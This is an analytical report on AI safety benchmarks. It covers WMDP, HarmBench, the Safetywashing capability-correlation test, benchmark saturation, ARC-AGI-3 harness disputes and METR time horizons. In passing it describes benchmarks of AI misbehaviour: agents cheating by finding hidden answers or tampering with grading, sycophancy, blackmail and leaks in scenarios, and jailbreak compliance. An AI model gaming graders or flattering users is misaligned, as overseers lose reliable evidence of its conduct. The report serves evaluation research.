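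The link between WMDP and xAI is also unusually close, because the WMDP paper lists both xAI and SecureBio as affiliations. xAI's adoption of WMDP shows that working with a developer is a good way to get a test into its policy. It is weaker evidence that a company will act on the results of a test published by a university group it has never dealt with.

Li and colleagues hoped that WMDP would inform NIST's risk-management framework for AI. They proposed that models scoring above some threshold could be examined more closely, for example by biosecurity experts trying to get dangerous help from them. Such a rule would be a clear case of influence, since the score would trigger an action, but the proposal isn't evidence that any institute adopted it. The benchmark also has a technical drawback in this role, because its biology score depends on a model's training data, and a developer could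 lower the score by applying RMU without preventing fine-tuning from restoring the dangerous knowledge.

### Why a score rarely settles a decision

Part of the reason is how safety benchmarks are scored. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 of them, including HarmBench. For 166, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those include a principled reason for the degrees they use. If two models each comply with 10 out of 200 harmful requests, both have an attack success rate of 5%, even if one writes ten insulting posts and the other gives useful help with ten weapons.

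A developer deciding whether to release a model wants a measure closer to expected harm, which depends on how often people will make each kind of request, how often the model will comply, and how bad the result will be. HarmBench measures how often the model complies with a fixed list of requests and attacks. Yu and colleagues calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose, depending on how common the requests are in practice. They also point out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

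This criticism is fair, but it is hard for a public benchmark to address because outsiders don't know how often a company's customers ask for help with a crime. The company does, and it could combine its own records with HarmBench's results to get a much better estimate than either would give alone. HarmBench also reports results by subject area, so a developer who cares mostly about weapons can look at only those results. The single average is mainly useful for checking whether a new defence is better than the last one, which is the comparison the HarmBench team set out to provide.

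Yu's team also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks test only known risks, with triggers chosen in advance. This is true of HarmBench's fixed list of behaviours, although its attack programs do search for new prompts. It is also true of WMDP. Li's team acknowledged that a static set of questions can't anticipate new threats and warned that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

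### Newer tests by 2026

The main change in safety benchmarks since 2024 is a shift from testing what a chatbot writes to testing what an agent does. AgentHarm, from October 2024, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and cybercrime, each of which takes several steps with tools. An attack gets full marks only if the jailbroken agent can still complete the task. HarmBench's scoring deliberately leaves out competence to isolate willingness to comply, so a developer has reason to use both benchmarks. AgentHarm found that leading models complied surprisingly often without any jailbreak.

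CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety added in September 2026, measures how often agents cheat on difficult assignments when given the opportunity, for example by finding hidden answers or interfering with the grading. The benchmark does not involve malicious users.

Biology evaluations have moved from testing facts towards testing practical skill. CAIS and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which combines text and images in its questions, in April 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a troubleshooting test on which a frontier model scored 43.8% and experts scored 22.1%. It also cites an uplift study, run on computers rather than in a laboratory, in which novices with AI assistance did about four times as well as those without. These results are more relevant to a developer's release decision than scores on textbook-style questions, and developers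 now run similar tests privately. The review still describes WMDP mainly as a way to evaluate methods for removing knowledge from models. This is a narrower use than measuring the danger of a frontier model, but academics can do it with a small open model and compare their results with those from the past two years.

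## Whether safety scores rise with scale alone

A safety benchmark can steer developers towards safety only if they have to work on safety to improve the score. If the score rises whenever models get larger, developers will raise it without working on safety, and the academic who built the benchmark has added little. A company could also pass off a more capable model as a safer one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to find the benchmarks that allow this.

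### The test, worked by hand

Ren and colleagues run many models on a set of capability benchmarks and combine each model's results into one general capability score. They then check whether the most capable models also do best on a safety benchmark.

The combined score is the first principal component of the models' capability benchmark scores. The first step in calculating it is to put all the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these standardised scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) When models that are good at one task tend to be good at the others, this number captures most of the differences between them.

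For the comparison with safety, they use Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models, ranked from 1 (lowest) to 5:

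| Model | Knowledge exam (%) | Maths test (%) | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (%) (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.0 (1) | 35 (2) | 70 (2) |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.5 (2) | 30 (1) | 90 (5) |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.5 (4) | 50 (4) | 60 (1) |
| D | 60 | 20 | 0.0 (3) | 45 (3) | 80 (4) |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 (5) | 60 (5) | 75 (3) |

Model E scores 20 points above average on both capability tests. Each test has a standard deviation of 14.1, so both of E's standardised scores are 1.41. The first principal component of two positively correlated tests gives each a weight of 1/√2, so E's capability score is (1.41 + 1.41)/√2 = 2.0. The component captures 85% of the variation in the two tests.

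On truthfulness, only A and B rank differently than they do on capability, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreaks, the squared differences are 1, 9, 9, 1 and 4, which sum to 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. A developer could expect its next, more capable model to score higher on truthfulness, but would have to do something besides increasing capability to make it resist more jailbreaks. A real test needs far more than five models, because even if the truthfulness ranks were random, 5 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.9.

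### Which scores rose with capability in 2024

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, all with public weights. Base models have not been fine-tuned for conversation. They calculated the capability score from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. The score captured 71% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78% among base models.

They judge what counts as a high correlation by comparison with the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores correlate at about 0.82. They call anything below 0.40 low. Among the chat models, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

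| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that fooled older models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as graded by a model | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.80 |
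| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 | −0.32 |
| HarmBench (four kinds of attack) | Refusing harmful requests | −0.18 to −0.43 | −0.62 to −0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP (three fields) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.88 to −0.93 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general capability. They found a similar pattern with training compute, which had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores. The set included QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers had used in work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

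HarmBench passes the test among chat models, which fits the HarmBench paper's finding that larger models within a family were no harder to break. The stronger negative result for base models probably arises because they have had little or no training to refuse, so more capable ones are better at carrying out harmful requests.

Ren and colleagues treat WMDP as safe from safetywashing because a developer can't improve a model's safety score on it by making the model more capable. But WMDP's correlation with general capability is −0.88, about as strong as QuALITY's 0.89 but in the opposite direction. For ordinary models, WMDP therefore adds little to what MMLU already shows. It is much more informative when someone tests a model before and after removing hazardous knowledge from it, as WMDP's builders intended.

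The Center for AI Safety led this study, so its researchers were evaluating some of their own benchmarks. The results were good for HarmBench and WMDP but bad for ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image-recognition models often misclassify. Hendrycks had led the work on both ETHICS and ImageNet-A, so it is less likely that the researchers chose the method to favor the Center's benchmarks.

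### Small changes in what a test measures

Safety benchmarks on the same topic can correlate with capability in opposite directions. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is right, which is a kind of knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI tests how a model acts when ruthless behaviour is rewarded. In BBQ, a test of social bias, some questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. Other BBQ questions supply the missing facts and so test reading comprehension, and scores on those had a correlation of 0.77. BBQ includes this second kind mainly for comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

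Calibration is the clearest case, because the mathematics shows where capability gets in. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what happened, which counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right a share a of the time when its confidence is c, the score is the average of

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the left-hand term of the Brier score measures calibration. Once a model is right more than half the time, the other term shrinks as its accuracy rises. Suppose one model is 70% confident and right 55% of the time, and a better one is 95% confident and right 80% of the time. Both are overconfident by 15 points, but their Brier scores are 0.27 and 0.18, so the more capable model looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. Ren and colleagues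 recommend keeping only the calibration term and taking its square root, which lowered the correlation to 0.20.

An academic can make this kind of repair without a large computer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does something similar for honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it appears to believe, so knowing more facts doesn't by itself raise the score. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

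### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues accept that if a safety score rises reliably with capability, the problem may be on its way to being solved, and they advise researchers to move on to problems that will persist as models grow. ANLI scores rose as later models became more capable in general, even though the benchmark's questions were chosen because they fooled leading models of the time.

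However, a rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If five models avoid a dangerous error 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54% of the time, and the more capable models do better, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the best one still makes the error 46% of the time. Ren and colleagues also look at the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability does. An academic should extrapolate that slope to the level of safety people need, and ask whether models will reach that level before they become dangerous.

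The correlation also doesn't prove that scale caused the improvement, because developers with more money can afford both larger models and more safety training. But the base models have had little or none of that training, and their scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS still correlated with capability at 0.70. Developers' safety work is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlation on these two benchmarks.

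A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful for testing a method if the researcher compares the same model with and without the method. The Brier score works well for this. Ren and colleagues reply that such rules have rarely lasted once a benchmark became popular. They argue that builders should remove the influence of capability from the score itself, and the BBQ case supports them.

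### Noise can look like independence

A benchmark that marked answers by tossing a coin would have no correlation with capability, so it would pass the test. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation says nothing about a benchmark's quality. Less extreme noise has a similar effect. If the capability score is accurate, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the safety score)

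where reliability is the correlation between two equivalent versions of the test. A safety property with a true correlation of 0.8 would show only 0.4 on a test with a reliability of 0.25, which is right at the threshold for "low".

The small number of models also makes the correlations uncertain. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.7, and a measured 0.80 with values from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The study is therefore better at showing that a benchmark tracks capability than at showing that it doesn't. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges suggest, since the models weren't independent and eight of the 26 belonged to one family, Qwen 1.5.

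One way to rule out noise is to check whether different tests of the same property agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data and code from *Safetywashing* and compared the benchmarks that had passed. Most correlated little with one another, but the three sets of jailbreaks clearly agreed. Some of this agreement comes from their shared use of HarmBench's list of harmful requests, but pure noise would not produce it. The weak agreement among the rest suggests that the benchmarks do not all measure a single property called safety.

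### Whether the 2024 pattern still holds

Later studies have repeated parts of this work on newer models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. That agrees with the 2024 finding that scores on tests of behaviour often don't improve with capability. But this comparison treats LMArena ratings as a measure of capability, and Ren and colleagues had tested them as a measure of alignment, which shows how unsettled the categories are.

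The closest thing to a replication is by five independent researchers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour. One was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and the other was refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks. They started with 21 models from 2024 and 2025, then added about 20 more:

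| Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability, first 21 models | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 (41 models) |

Both correlations rose, but the margin of error for each change includes zero, so the data can't establish whether capable models are becoming safer. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and they call all their analyses exploratory. Neither correlation in the enlarged set reaches 0.40, so the 2024 conclusion about jailbreaks holds for now.

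Their results show that running the test on only a few models can mislead. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe, the share of safe records that models labelled correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20.

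The developer seemed to matter more than capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in rank on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. These figures are rough because few developers contributed more than a handful of models. But they suggest that developers' choices can change such scores, which is encouraging for academics who want to influence developers.

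### Whether a safety score measures safety

A benchmark can be independent of capability and reliable, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's research centre of about 100 critiques, lists poor construct validity among the systemic problems with current benchmarks. This has practical consequences because, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

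R-Judge shows how a scoring rule can undermine validity. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its labels are correct. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score beats those of five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

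In AgentHarm, a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. In tests of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest at science questions, got the best AgentHarm safety score. Its score could reflect refusals, incompetence or both. A developer needs to know which, because a more capable model could complete the harmful tasks that this one tried and failed.

The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues raises wider doubts about validity. Of these benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only known risks, 33 look for new examples of a known kind of risk, and five draw on well-documented problems that safety researchers have mostly ignored, such as failures on unfamiliar data. Only two look for unforeseen risks, one by using a language model to write large numbers of tests and the other by letting several models interact.

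Most of the benchmarks (79%) use pass or fail rates. Most (68%) also test single exchanges, although people usually have longer conversations with chatbots and increasingly use models as agents.

They object to "proxy chains" because each step from harm to score can lose part of what matters. A benchmark for toxic language, for example, is meant to measure harm to the people who read a chatbot's replies. The builder replaces those people with a fixed set of prompts, and their reactions with a program that rates each reply from 0 to 1. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are threats rated 0.9, and the other 90 are rude and rated 0.43. The average is 0.48. If the developer makes only the rude replies milder, so that they are rated 0.16, the average falls by about half, to 0.23, but users receive as many threats as before.

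### Which remedies an academic can use

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, and several take almost no effort. Builders can list the risks their benchmark leaves out, which only 34% of the 210 benchmarks do, and record the exact version of every model and prompt. They can also report margins of error. Yu and colleagues criticise AIR 2024, a benchmark built on government regulations and company policies, for reporting a refusal rate of 89% without a margin of error.

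Other remedies depend on information that academics rarely have, such as how often real users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues also want builders to estimate severity, and in one example they put a medium-sized platform's expected losses at around $10,000 a year. That approach suits frequent, modest harms, but nobody has a solid basis for estimating the probability or cost of a biological attack that has never happened. In that case, a dollar figure could mislead more than a plain failure rate. Their proposed safety margins have the same problem, since nobody knows whether to multiply the measured risk by 2 or by 100.

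They also recommend revising benchmarks continually. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an evolving safety benchmark, found its modernised prompts harder on average, with the largest drops mostly among models that already complied more readily. An unchanged benchmark would not have shown this. Revision therefore improves validity, but models tested on different versions cannot be compared directly unless someone reruns the older models on the new prompts. Revision also commits a university group to years of upkeep.

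The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is mainly worked examples and the AIR 2024 case study. A stronger test would be whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict real incidents better than those that don't.

### Choosing what to measure

An academic can check most of this with a pilot of a few hundred items before committing a year to a benchmark. The results above suggest these criteria:

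- More capable models shouldn't already be solving the problem. The group should run the pilot on at least 25 public models from several developers, include base models, and look at the slope as well as the correlation. If the trend will reach an acceptable level soon, the year is better spent on something else.
- The score should be reliable. Two halves of the pilot should rank the models in much the same order, because otherwise a low correlation with capability means nothing.
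- A model shouldn't be able to do well by always giving the same answer, refusing everything or failing at the task. Each of these is easy to simulate or count separately.
- A better score should mean less harm. The builder should be able to describe each step between the two and name a change that would raise the score without helping anyone. If such a change is easy to make, developers will probably find it.
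- Developers should be able to improve the score through choices about safety. Large differences between equally capable models from different companies are a good sign.

These criteria also help a group choose a method. If the pilot reveals a problem that persists in larger models, and a good benchmark for it already exists, the group can start on a remedy at once. Ren and colleagues suggest judging such a remedy partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. A training technique that did this for jailbreaks would make HarmBench scores rise with capability, and researchers could then move on to other problems.

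## How benchmarks saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models all get nearly the same score. It then stops being useful, even if it measures the right property. MMLU took four to five years to saturate, and some newer benchmarks have come close within months. Part of the case for building evaluations is that datasets last longer than methods, and faster saturation weakens that argument.

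### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score anyone can expect. If the top models are tied at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, because a new kind of model may break the tie. The definition of saturation leaves out human performance, since models can all beat people on a test and still score differently from one another.

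Their index uses the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the usual standard error of the difference between two scores, but with √n in place of n. S is 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Saturation is "low" when S is between 0.01 and 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

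Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90% on 1,000 questions. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, about 31.6, so SE is 0.072, R is 0.28 and S is 0.93, which is very high. If the formula used the full 1,000, SE would be 0.013, R would be 1.56 and S would be 0.09, which is low. Even then, the difference between the two models would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires R to be at least 1.96.

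Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. The extra uncertainty is also reasonable because leaderboard scores vary with the prompt and the scoring rule, and adding questions doesn't remove that variation. But there is no particular reason to choose the square root, which treats 1,000 questions as if they were 32 and 10,000 as 100.

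When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice by using the full number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, though the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). They report that most changes were between neighbouring categories, but the benchmark in the example falls by three categories because using the full n raises S to the power of √n. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and scores around 90% would stay in the top category only if the first and fifth models were within about 0.4 points of each other. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than any count of saturated benchmarks.

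The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If the two models in the example had scored 22% and 20%, S would be 0.96, higher than before. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so a new test on which every model does badly can count as saturated. They acknowledge that a tie at a low score doesn't mean models have mastered the task.

### What predicted saturation in 60 benchmarks

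The 60 benchmarks are all text-only. Most came from 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and each of those benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports. By the index, 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Relation to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 to 114 months old | Older ones somewhat more saturated |
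| Number of questions | A few dozen to hundreds of thousands | Larger ones less saturated |
| Who wrote the questions | Experts, online workers, models or programs | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages |
| Access to the questions | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Templates | 14 with templated questions, 46 without | No significant difference |
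| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones more saturated, but also older |
| Popularity | Citations and mentions in developers' reports | No significant relation after adjusting for age |

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, age and size predicted saturation most consistently, but both results are weaker than they sound. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% are saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend is not statistically significant by itself. The figure for young benchmarks is surprisingly high, perhaps because some are so hard that the top models are tied at low scores.

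The effect of a benchmark's size is partly built into the index, S. If the models' scores stay at 92% and 90%, S falls from 0.98 for a test of 100 questions to 0.93 for 1,000, 0.78 for 10,000 and 0.46 for 100,000. The advice to write more questions is sound, but it follows from the statistics of sampling, and the 60 benchmarks add little evidence for it.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. This finding has attracted attention because many builders hide their questions to make a benchmark last. But the study included only four private benchmarks, too few to support the conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so secrecy could still have a large benefit. Builders also have other reasons to hide questions, such as keeping them out of training data.

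The result on expert authorship would help universities most, because their strength is subject knowledge. However, the expert-written and crowdsourced benchmarks differ in age, which Akhtar and colleagues say makes the comparison uncertain. They cite ARC-AGI, among others, as an expert-written benchmark that has lasted, but scores on its first two versions have since come close to the ceiling.

The study found almost no correlation (0.05) between how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports and its saturation, so popularity didn't seem to shorten a benchmark's life. This is the most encouraging result for academics who want developers to use their benchmarks. But nearly every benchmark in the study was already well known, so the comparison is between popular benchmarks and very popular ones.

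The sample also contains few safety benchmarks. It includes AIR 2024 and TruthfulQA, but not HarmBench or WMDP. The results are mainly about tests of general ability, on which developers compete openly. A safety benchmark may take longer to saturate if fewer people are trying to raise its score.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it hasn't seen before. In the first two versions, the system sees pairs of coloured grids, infers how one becomes the other, and applies the same change to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation runs public competitions on the puzzles.

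The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and that year's best competition entry scored 24.03% on its hidden puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Competition entrants, who work under tight computing limits, caught up soon afterwards. In the results announced on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model entry won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% target (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*; press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had already said that 2026 would be the last year for this version, so the competition used it for two seasons.

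ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It puts the model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes ten times as many actions as this person to finish a level gets 1%, one that takes three times as many gets 11%, and one that takes 10% more gets 83%. A model can therefore finish some levels and still score very low, and its score can jump when it solves the same levels in fewer actions.

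The next scores come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary, and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's own standardised test software, or harness, which connects the model to the game:

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | The Decoder |
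| About April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | Alberto |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | Alberto |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | Alberto |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | ARC Prize |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | Faisal |

The harness may have changed slightly over time, so small differences between early and late scores mean little, but the rise is far too large for such changes to explain. In July, Alberto extrapolated the trend and guessed that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year.

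Whether he was right depends on the harness. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% on the standard harness, so ARC-AGI-3 still separated the leading models clearly. With a "provider adapter", which lets a model carry its reasoning from one move to the next, the same two models scored 100% and 97.5%, leaving almost no room for improvement.

The argument over harnesses had begun in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves and summarise older material instead of cutting it off. The article compares this with the official 7.8%, which would make it a fivefold increase, but "tripled" fits better with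 the 13.3% Sol had scored on the public games, so the 38.3% is probably also for those games. Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out software made specially for the benchmark.

Special software built around a model, called a harness, can greatly raise its scores on known games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but they reran games with low scores and kept the better result, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the score. Such gains may not carry over to new games. In an earlier test with another hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

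The official scores, by contrast, are for games that the public can't see, and they still rose from under 1% to over 80% in less than nine months. This is better evidence than the four private benchmarks that a benchmark can saturate quickly even when its questions are hidden. Developers could still see the format. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

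### When a test runs out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports a model's performance as a length of time instead of a percentage. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, so it might seem immune to saturation.

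A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. Estimating a horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR had too few long tasks.

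Making the tasks longer only postpones the problem. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for the horizons of models since 2024. Even if horizons double only every four months, they will grow 512-fold in three years. A test that could measure 16 hours at the start would then need tasks of about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Nobody can recruit people to complete hundreds of such tasks for comparison. Small groups can still test long tasks one at a time, but that would be closer to a case study than a benchmark.

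MirrorCode, which METR is building with Epoch AI, is meant to avoid this limit by having adjustable difficulty. The model receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The originals can range from about ten lines of code to tens of millions. Tom Adamczewski, who leads the work, told Epoch AI's podcast that models had solved many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. The largest program they had definitely reproduced was a converter for a text format, whose original had about 16,000 lines. He guessed that reproducing it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Models hadn't finished the hardest tasks, based on programs of around 100,000 lines, but he expected they might with a larger budget.

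### The case for short-lived benchmarks

Adamczewski and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, think people worry too much about saturation. Harder benchmarks cost more to build, but they argue that their results are also worth more as models become more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, the team with the only useful one would be in a very strong position. Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue, which is also growing quickly.

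Burnham also thinks benchmark builders have faced this before. Models of roughly GPT-4's level saturated simple language tests, and models trained to reason at length before answering saturated several mathematics tests. Each time, people found harder questions. Some tests lasted through the shift to reasoning models, such as GPQA, which appeared in late 2023 and by his estimate took about two years to saturate. He thinks any task that someone wants done could become a new benchmark if a model still can't do it after someone has spent half a day trying to help it.

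His boldest claim is that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on the day it's released. People may have a vague impression that models have improved, and they can learn from a high score what the improvement consists of. He admits that such quick saturation is a little disappointing for the benchmark's builder.

A safety evaluation that shows models have just become able to help with a dangerous task provides valuable information, even if it is never used to rank another model. Saturation is good news when it means that models have really mastered a safe behaviour.

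On a test of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, though, a score near the ceiling does not show how dangerous the model is. Researchers then have to build a harder test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous. If that takes a year, decisions about several generations of models may have to rely on weaker evidence.

The defence is less persuasive about who should do the work. Burnham and Adamczewski have permanent jobs building benchmarks, so when one saturates they can start the next. A university group that spent its only grant on a benchmark that saturates may have no money for another, and its student still needs a thesis. Adamczewski, the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, also said the project would have gone much faster with three. As benchmarks saturate sooner, speed matters more, which favours organisations that already have engineers and test software.

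Their practical advice helps close the gap. Both recommend starting with a small trial and releasing it early. Adamczewski contrasts this with the academic habit of sharing nothing for months until the paper is polished. He guesses that AI tools roughly double his own speed, though he notes that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham finds that the tools still lack taste in choosing tasks, so expert judgement, which a university can supply, remains scarce.

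### A doctorate longer than a benchmark's life

Models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its launch, which is much less time than a doctorate takes. Time spent building a benchmark shortens its useful life, because models improve in the meantime. Suppose today's models fail a task in a pilot, and the best models will master it 24 months later. A group that takes 12 months to build the full benchmark and 6 more to publish it gets 6 months of use. If the group instead releases a smaller version after 4 months, it gets 20 months of use. These numbers are invented, but they show how a delay can reduce a benchmark's usefulness more than its imperfections would.

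A student can reduce the risk by choosing a thesis question that outlasts any one set of tasks, such as when agents cheat or how well safeguards survive fine-tuning. The student might build a small benchmark in the first year, then develop harder versions or explain why models fail. An adjustable test like MirrorCode could also help, though designing one takes more thought than collecting questions. If models saturate the first version quickly, the student has still learned something about how the ability develops.

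Another option is to build a benchmark whose usefulness doesn't depend on how frontier models score. For example, researchers can still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods on a small model. Such a benchmark stays useful until the methods themselves reach the best possible score, which can take much longer, though the results may not carry over to frontier models.

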